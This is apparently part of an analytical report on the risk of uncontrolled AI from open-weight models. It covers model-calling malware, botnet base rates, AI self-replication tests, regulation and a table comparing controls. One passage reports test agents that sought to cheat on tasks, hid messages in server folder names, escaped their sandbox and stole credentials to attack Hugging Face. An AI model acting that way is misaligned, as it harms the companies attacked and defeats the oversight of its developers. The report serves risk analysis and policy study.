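Criminals and spies already use malware that queries a language model while it runs. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, found APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, using a program called PROMPTSTEAL. The program is disguised as an image generator, but in the background it uses a model, through Hugging Face's online service, to write commands that collect information about the computer and copy documents. Google said this was the first time it had seen such malware in live operations.

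Google's announcement also covered PROMPTFLUX, which calls Google's Gemini model and tries to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. News reports often mention it together with PROMPTSTEAL, but in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, Larsen, an analyst on the Google team, describes PROMPTSTEAL as a tool in live use and PROMPTFLUX as experimental.

In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on HONESTCUE, malware that requests code from Gemini and runs it as part of an attack. Larsen (2026) later described PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that also uses Gemini. Generating parts of an attack while it runs makes malware harder to recognise, because security software often searches for known code.

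In all of these programs, a person chose the purpose, and the model filled in technical details. As far as the published descriptions show, none of them works out its own way from machine to machine as the Toronto worm does. They also depend on models hosted by others, who can block their requests, as Google can for Gemini and Hugging Face can on its own service. Malware that called a model on the attacker's own server couldn't be blocked this way, though defenders could look for that server.

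Most hackers seem to use AI in more ordinary ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI makes them more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. This is misuse, since the hackers still control the AI.

### Botnets as a base rate

A botnet is a group of infected devices that obey a remote operator. Botnets don't need AI, but they help in estimating how many neglected machines an uncontrolled AI system could occupy, and for how long. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* says that Kimwolf, a botnet reported in 2025, contained more than 1.8 million Android devices. A later report in the Bulgarian daily *24 Chasa* puts it above two million. Such counts are rough, but they leave little doubt that cheap household devices can host unwanted software on a very large scale.

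The Kimwolf botnet was also conspicuous. Its devices contacted their control server so often that the server's address briefly ranked above Google in a chart of the most visited internet addresses. Investigators usually disrupt a botnet by seizing its control servers or taking over the addresses that the infected devices contact, so that the devices receive no more orders.

Malware can persist after a successful effort to stop it. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers belonging to Emotet, a botnet active since 2014, and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. A group of companies blocked the addresses that the Conficker worm of 2008 used to receive instructions, but infected computers kept turning up for more than a decade because nobody had cleaned them.

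Mirai, malware that infected cameras and home routers in 2016, is the closest parallel to open weights. Its creators pleaded guilty the following year, but by then one of them had published the source code. Other people have been building new botnets from it since.

The evidence gives more reason to worry that an AI worm could persist than that it would be powerful. Anthropic's 15 networked television boxes ran a model at only 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. If breaking into a new device took 300 such replies, each attempt would take the group of boxes about nine days.

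However, a network the size of Kimwolf could form 120,000 groups of 15 boxes, which together could make more than 13,000 attempts a day. This is a high estimate of what the worm could do, because it assumes that boxes in different homes could work together as fast as boxes on one laboratory network, and that the small model could complete an attack, which nobody has shown.

According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, an AI replicator might also be harder to take down because it would have no centralised off-switch. But only copies that carried their own model would lack one, and in Anthropic's test the model, GLM-5.2, ran on a separate server.

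### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of AI agents attacking a real company began inside a frontier laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model, with their normal safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave messages in the folder names of an internal server that supplied software packages. They then used flaws in that server to reach the internet.

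Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. They shared stolen credentials and gave one another assignments, and new arrivals joined projects already under way. Clark had asked about similar coordination in February, and these records made it possible to check for it.

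The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Within 13 hours the agents had gone from running code on one machine to having administrator access in several clusters. This was a containment breach, because the agents acted well outside the systems OpenAI had confined them to. But OpenAI still held the weights and ran every agent, so it could switch them all off.

The attack ended without OpenAI shutting it down. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July. Its staff had received a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but they decided the test could continue.

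By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down the family of internal models and locking away their weights. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July. OpenAI also discovered that agents running a different internal model had found keys that the earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left on other machines, even when the developer controls every copy of the model.

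Hugging Face's immediate defence would have been much the same if the model responsible had had public weights. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, Hugging Face had removed the intruder. It had also closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without help from the model's developer. It still did not know whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

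If the agents had run on a downloaded model, their operator could have restarted them from another server after they lost access, and no developer could have shut down the whole family of models. Investigators would probably have lacked the transcripts that revealed the agents' purpose. METR said after the incident that outside investigators need to know which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Someone running a downloaded model could delete the records of this information or never keep them.

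The operator would also have needed to supply the computing power. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents as part of routine testing, more than most outsiders could afford to run. A small group might be able to run a few dozen. Wijk and colleagues found that together, the agents reached some milestones that they could not have reached alone, so fewer agents might have done less damage per agent as well as less in total.

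Public weights helped the defenders in this case. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A ban on capable open models would have removed that option.

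### No confirmed case so far

As of mid-October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a self-sustaining AI system that no person or organisation can stop. *24 Chasa* reports that Anthropic's research that month came with a statement that fully autonomous, self-replicating AI did not yet exist. That statement covers only AI that replicates, and a single abandoned agent on a prepaid server could be uncontrolled without copying itself if nobody knew where it was.

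The lack of reports is better evidence against some kinds of uncontrolled AI than others. An agent that attacked companies or spread quickly would attract security researchers, who have good reasons to publish what they find. An agent that did odd jobs, or sent the same fraudulent messages that people send, might go unnoticed, and an investigator who did find it might not realise that no person was controlling it.

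If each quiet agent had an independent 5 percent chance of being publicly reported, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of 20 agents had been reported. For 100 agents, the chance would be 0.6 percent. The true chance of discovery is unknown, and it may be much lower for agents running open weights under false names. If it were 1 percent, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of 100 agents had been reported.

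## What institutions propose and what each control covers

Governments, companies and expert panels have to plan for uncontrolled AI without a confirmed case to study. Their assessments show what informed people believed at the time, and sometimes what those people's employers could accept, but add little new evidence about how AI systems behave.

### Official assessments

More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It says open-weight models have large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources, but warns that nobody can recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and their misuse is harder to trace.

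The conclusion about current systems is somewhat dated, because the experts considered research published before December 2025 and the systems have changed since. At that point, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Palisade's replication chains and the Toronto worm came later, but neither disproves the conclusion, since both spread only among machines that researchers had made vulnerable.

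The experts describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Open weights make waiting riskier because nobody can withdraw them once the danger is clear.

In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but warned that people might cause one by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, which they compared to an invasive species. They cited projects whose agents were said to earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, though the public evidence does not fully support that claim.

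The Singapore group also created a separate research area for society's ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents, because prevention efforts were falling short. For open weights in particular, it advised preparing for misuse that no developer can prevent.

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they lacked evidence that open release makes it worse. But they took their limits on release from an earlier framework whose "red lines" include loss of control, so a developer who followed their advice would still suspend the release of a model that crossed that line. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, has a commercial interest in where its red lines are set.

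### How company policies treat replication

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had not explained the 2024 change.

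When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. These general aims don't explain why replication should matter less than before. The company may have come to see automated AI research as the greater danger. In March 2025 it set two thresholds for such research, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and another for dramatically speeding up AI progress. An agent that could only rent servers and copy itself would reach neither threshold.

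OpenAI moved replication from its tracked categories to its research categories in April 2025, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release. The company's Preparedness Framework reserves the tracked categories for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Replication fits these criteria better now than it did then, because researchers have since measured it from break-in to working copy and removing every copy could prove impossible. It is still uncertain whether the harm would be severe, so a company could reasonably leave replication off the tracked list.

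*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the company's earlier policy covered "containment", which includes stopping a model from sending out its own weights as well as stopping outsiders from stealing them. The 2024 version covered only security. This change in wording may matter for the route in which a model publishes its own weights. Many defences against thieves, such as limits on how much data can leave the network, would also hinder the model, though security teams may overlook an agent with legitimate access.

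Even strict company thresholds would apply only to a company's own models. If Anthropic and OpenAI both restored replication to their lists of thresholds, they might delay their own models, but not a new Qwen or GLM model.

### What the law requires of open-weight developers

The European Union's AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer who publishes the weights under a free licence is exempt from this requirement but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

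This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to an outside analysis of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

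Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, acknowledges how hard it is to monitor a model after open release. The Code therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model. Someone who later alters the model has few duties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, they generally count as a developer only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

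California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. Open-weight developers are not exempt, but they can report only the incidents they hear about.

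Both laws use training compute to decide which models need attention, but capable models can fall below their limits. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took under 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European limit and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The European Commission can still designate a model below its limit on other grounds.

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules mainly address content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected behaviour. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover somebody who runs a downloaded model privately. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends clearer rules on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security for open models.

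The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures since January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring safety reports from developers of advanced models. A voluntary agreement between the White House and AI companies can cover open-weight developers that sign it, but it does not cover foreign developers that have not signed or anyone who has downloaded a model.

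None of these rules requires an operator to keep a working way to stop a privately run agent. They regulate developers and public services, but a person who abandons an agent may not be a developer or run a public service.

### What open release offers

Restrictions on open release also limit outside scrutiny, because a hosted service rarely lets outsiders study a model's internal workings, retrain it as an attacker would, or check whether the developer described it accurately. Much of what researchers know about removing safeguards and about self-replication comes from experiments on open-weight models. But developers of these models seldom publish the training data and code, so nobody else can reproduce the models from scratch.

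Open weights also have practical uses that are hard to replace. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt one to their language. Security teams can use one to process evidence that a hosted model refuses to handle, as Hugging Face did after the July attack.

Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also spread power, because more companies, countries and communities can build AI systems and influence how they are governed. The strongest models need expensive hardware, so the power to use them spreads mainly to organisations that can afford it. Open weights still reduce dependence on a handful of laboratories. This independence also makes uncontrolled AI possible, because the laboratory that released a model cannot cut off any of its users, whether a hospital or a criminal.

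Estimates of the economic benefits of open-weight AI are indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite one study that estimated open science to be worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another that projected open-source software would contribute about 2.2 percent of national incomes in the long run. Neither measured open-weight AI. The benefits are probably large, but these figures can't show whether the benefits outweigh the risk from any particular release.

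### Tiered and delayed release

A developer has options between publishing a model immediately and never publishing it. Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones. Green models can be fully released right away. Yellow models need limits, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while tests continue. Developers would suspend the release of red models.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and the company published the weights last. This delayed the full release somewhat and gave defenders a chance to prepare.

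The zone has to reflect what skilled people could turn the model into. Ordinary users may be unable to retrain a large model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version a well-funded team could make, and to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

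They also suggest lighter checks for models well behind the frontier. That makes sense for risks that stronger models have already made common. For uncontrolled AI, it would be better to base the checks on a fixed limit in replication tests than on a model's rank.

Staged release stops working as a control once the weights are public. It also requires every capable developer to cooperate. One company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release (Özcan et al.).

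### Checks by compute providers

An agent needs a machine to run on, which somebody usually has to rent or buy. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, ask who is responsible for an unattended agent, and investigate accounts that suddenly rent many more chips. These checks would mean more paperwork and less privacy for honest customers.

Chips with suitable hardware could do some of the checking by producing signed records of where they are, how much computation they have done and what kind of program they ran, without revealing the customer's data. The Singapore group hopes such records could help rival countries verify agreements. Engineers still have to make the method efficient and secure, and older chips would not support it.

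The non-proliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, applies this idea on a larger scale. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips somewhat like nuclear material, tracking where they are and keeping them from rogue groups. It also calls for better protection of model weights and for safeguards in the models. A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* summarises the aim as keeping both frontier models and large amounts of computing power from weaker actors. If the weights are already public, the plan has to rely on controlling access to chips.

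Small operations are much harder to stop by checking cloud customers. If 95 of 100 cloud companies check their customers properly, an agent still has five to choose from. Those five might not have 10,000 spare GPUs, but they would probably have one. Compute providers also cannot check an agent that runs on a home computer, and checks on paying customers will not catch one that steals computing time.

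### What a worldwide ban would take

Dickson thinks a worldwide ban on open models would probably need the cooperation of the United States, the EU, China and Russia. It would also be difficult to enforce. Severe penalties and determined policing have not removed child sexual abuse material from the internet, even though few people defend its distribution, whereas open models have millions of legitimate users.

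Dickson thinks a serious attempt to remove nearly all access might require something like philosopher Nick Bostrom's "High-Tech Panopticon", in which the authorities watch everyone all the time. He considers this unrealistic even within ten years unless a global catastrophe comes first.

The comparison with illegal files is strongest for small models, which people can store and run on ordinary computers. It is weaker for the largest models, because a film plays on any laptop, whereas a model that needs 64 specialised chips leaves electricity bills and purchase records. Governments could restrict the use of such models by inspecting data centres, without searching every home. These restrictions would become less effective as smaller models improved, so they would only be a temporary solution.

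Dickson's readers suggested alternatives. One wanted governments to shut down all frontier development immediately, which would also delay the open models that learn from it. A shutdown would not affect weights that people have already copied. Another reader preferred more openness and far greater spending on defence, assuming that bad actors already have dangerous models. This strategy would have to protect a great many systems whose owners spend little on security.

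### Hardening, tracing and takedown

Hardening means making machines harder to break into by repairing flaws, closing unused services, limiting repeated login attempts and monitoring for intruders. It protects against human hackers as well as AI worms, so the money is not wasted if the worms never appear. But every owner has to do the work, and many small organisations lack the staff.

Air and colleagues' results suggest that defenders may still have a chance to stop a model from being copied after a break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figures were 81 and 13 percent. A company could block large file transfers and new software on any machine that has no reason to host an AI model, though the tests did not include these defences.

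Hardening doesn't stop an agent that rents its server legally, so defenders need ways to find it. One proposal is to give agents digital identities linked to a responsible person or company. Websites could then refuse anonymous agents and complain to the owner when an identified agent misbehaved. Honest operators would adopt these identities more readily than dishonest ones, and the Singapore group reports that some popular agents already ignore websites' rules for automated visitors.

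Tse and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot monitor how their downloaded models are used could look for indirect signs of misuse. They could study abuse of similar hosted models, examine altered versions that people post publicly, and share warnings with other companies. This would reveal common methods of misuse but might miss a single agent doing something unusual.

Air and colleagues stress that once investigators find a spreading agent, they have to disable every copy. A single surviving copy could start spreading again. If investigators had an independent 95 percent chance of removing each copy, they would remove all the copies about 60 percent of the time if there were 10, but only 8 percent of the time if there were 50. Early removal is therefore much more effective than a larger effort later.

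A cloud company that shut down every suspicious machine would also interrupt legitimate research and automated business services, so it would need evidence and a way for customers to appeal. Both take time, during which a spreading agent could copy itself elsewhere.

### Whether stronger systems can defend against weaker ones

The AI control researcher who replied to Dickson expects aligned or controlled models to help defend against misaligned ones and to compete with them for resources. This is one of the best reasons to think safety work at the laboratories helps against uncontrolled AI elsewhere.

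Whether the defence works depends on timing. The best model can find a flaw before a weaker one does, but somebody then has to write a patch and install it on enough machines. A simple model of a worm shows how long that might take.

Suppose each copy attacks one machine an hour, and an attack on a vulnerable machine succeeds one time in three, as it did for Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's tests. If each copy makes m attempts before somebody removes it, the worm stops growing once the share of machines that are vulnerable falls below 3/m. That share has to fall below one in 80 if removal takes ten days (m = 240), but only below one in eight if removal takes one day (m = 24).

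Suppose every machine starts out vulnerable, and defenders need two months to get the strong model, find the flaws and write the repairs. After that, half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the repair every h months. The worm stops growing after 2 + h × log₂(m/3) months.

| Time for half the remaining machines to get the repair | Total time if removal takes one day | Total time if removal takes ten days |
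|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 3.5 months | 5.2 months |
| One month | 5 months | 8.3 months |
| Three months | 11 months | 21 months |

The best available comparison for the defenders' lead is the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that estimate as four to seven months. Only the fastest combination in the table fits within four months, and three of the six fit within seven. A longer lead would help, but so would removing copies sooner or installing repairs faster, and neither requires getting further ahead in AI.

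These numbers are illustrative. The model pessimistically assumes that every machine starts out vulnerable. If only one in ten did, the slow-removal case with monthly halving would take five months instead of 8.3. But the model also assumes, optimistically, that defenders find every flaw and that repairs keep spreading at the same rate. Many household devices never receive security updates, so no lead would be long enough to protect them.

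Laboratories can also shorten their effective lead by keeping a model from defenders. If a laboratory tests a model internally for three months before hospitals and software companies can use it, the delay reduces that lead by three months. But releasing the model earlier would give more people a chance to misuse it. Giving trusted defenders access first is a sensible compromise, though somebody has to decide whom to trust, and small organisations are likely to get access last.

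The defending models also have to be trustworthy, because they would need access to private code and important networks, where a misaligned model could do more damage than the worm. The researcher's argument therefore supports alignment and control work at the laboratories, but it depends on that work succeeding.

Even an excellent defence against hacking would not prevent some harms. One of Dickson's readers worries about biological weapons, which may be much easier to make than to defend against. An abandoned agent that pays its bills and sends persuasive fraudulent messages does not need to exploit software flaws. Stronger systems might filter its messages or undercut its prices, but it could keep running as long as it found a few victims.

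### Which controls cover which routes

The table shows how far each control can prevent the five routes from producing an AI system that nobody can stop. "Covered" means the control would normally be enough by itself. "Partly covered" means it would stop some cases or make them harder. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, and no experiment has tested the controls side by side.

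| Control | Released weights | Leaked, stolen or self-published weights | Independent training | Composite systems | Deliberate abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab containment | Not covered: the developer gives the weights away | Partly covered: good security stops many thefts, but insiders and agents have access | Not covered: someone else holds the model | Partly covered: the laboratory can cut off only the parts it hosts | Partly covered: works if the agent uses a hosted model |
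| Developer alignment | Partly covered: survives a download but not hostile retraining | Partly covered: makes self-publication less likely, but thieves can retrain the model | Not covered: the new developer decides the model's aims | Partly covered: parts may refuse only the steps that look harmful | Partly covered: the model may refuse to copy itself but still run unattended |
| Safeguards in weights | Partly covered: make retraining for harm more expensive | Partly covered: stay with the stolen copy until someone removes them | Not covered: the new developer can omit them | Not covered: another part can supply the missing ability | Not covered: an agent can keep running with ordinary skills |
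| Compute checks | Partly covered: catch large operations better than small ones | Partly covered: frontier models need many chips, but hosts may accept a disguised model | Partly covered: large training runs are visible, small ones are not | Partly covered: each provider sees only its own share | Partly covered: a small prepaid server looks ordinary |
| Hardening | Partly covered: slows spread by hacking, not by renting | Partly covered: can slow both the theft and later spread | Partly covered: limits spread but not training | Partly covered: repaired flaws stop any system that needs them | Not covered: a paying agent needs no break-in |
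| Takedown | Partly covered: slows new downloads but leaves old copies | Partly covered: hosts can delete files, but torrents remain | Partly covered: works on servers that investigators can find | Partly covered: works if the parts are hard to replace | Partly covered: one server is easy to stop once someone finds it |

No control fully covers any route. Lab containment comes closest for stolen weights because it can prevent the theft, but the laboratory has to stop every attempt.

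Using several controls together helps if they fail in different cases. If four controls each had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping a rogue system, only about 6 percent of such systems would get past all four. But real controls often share the same weaknesses. For example, an agent could run on a small open-weight model on a prepaid server, rented under a false name from a company that does not check its customers. The operator could have removed the model's refusals and lost the password, and the agent could earn a little money from dull work. It would not need to hack anything, deleting the public copy of the weights would not affect it, and nobody would have a reason to look for it.
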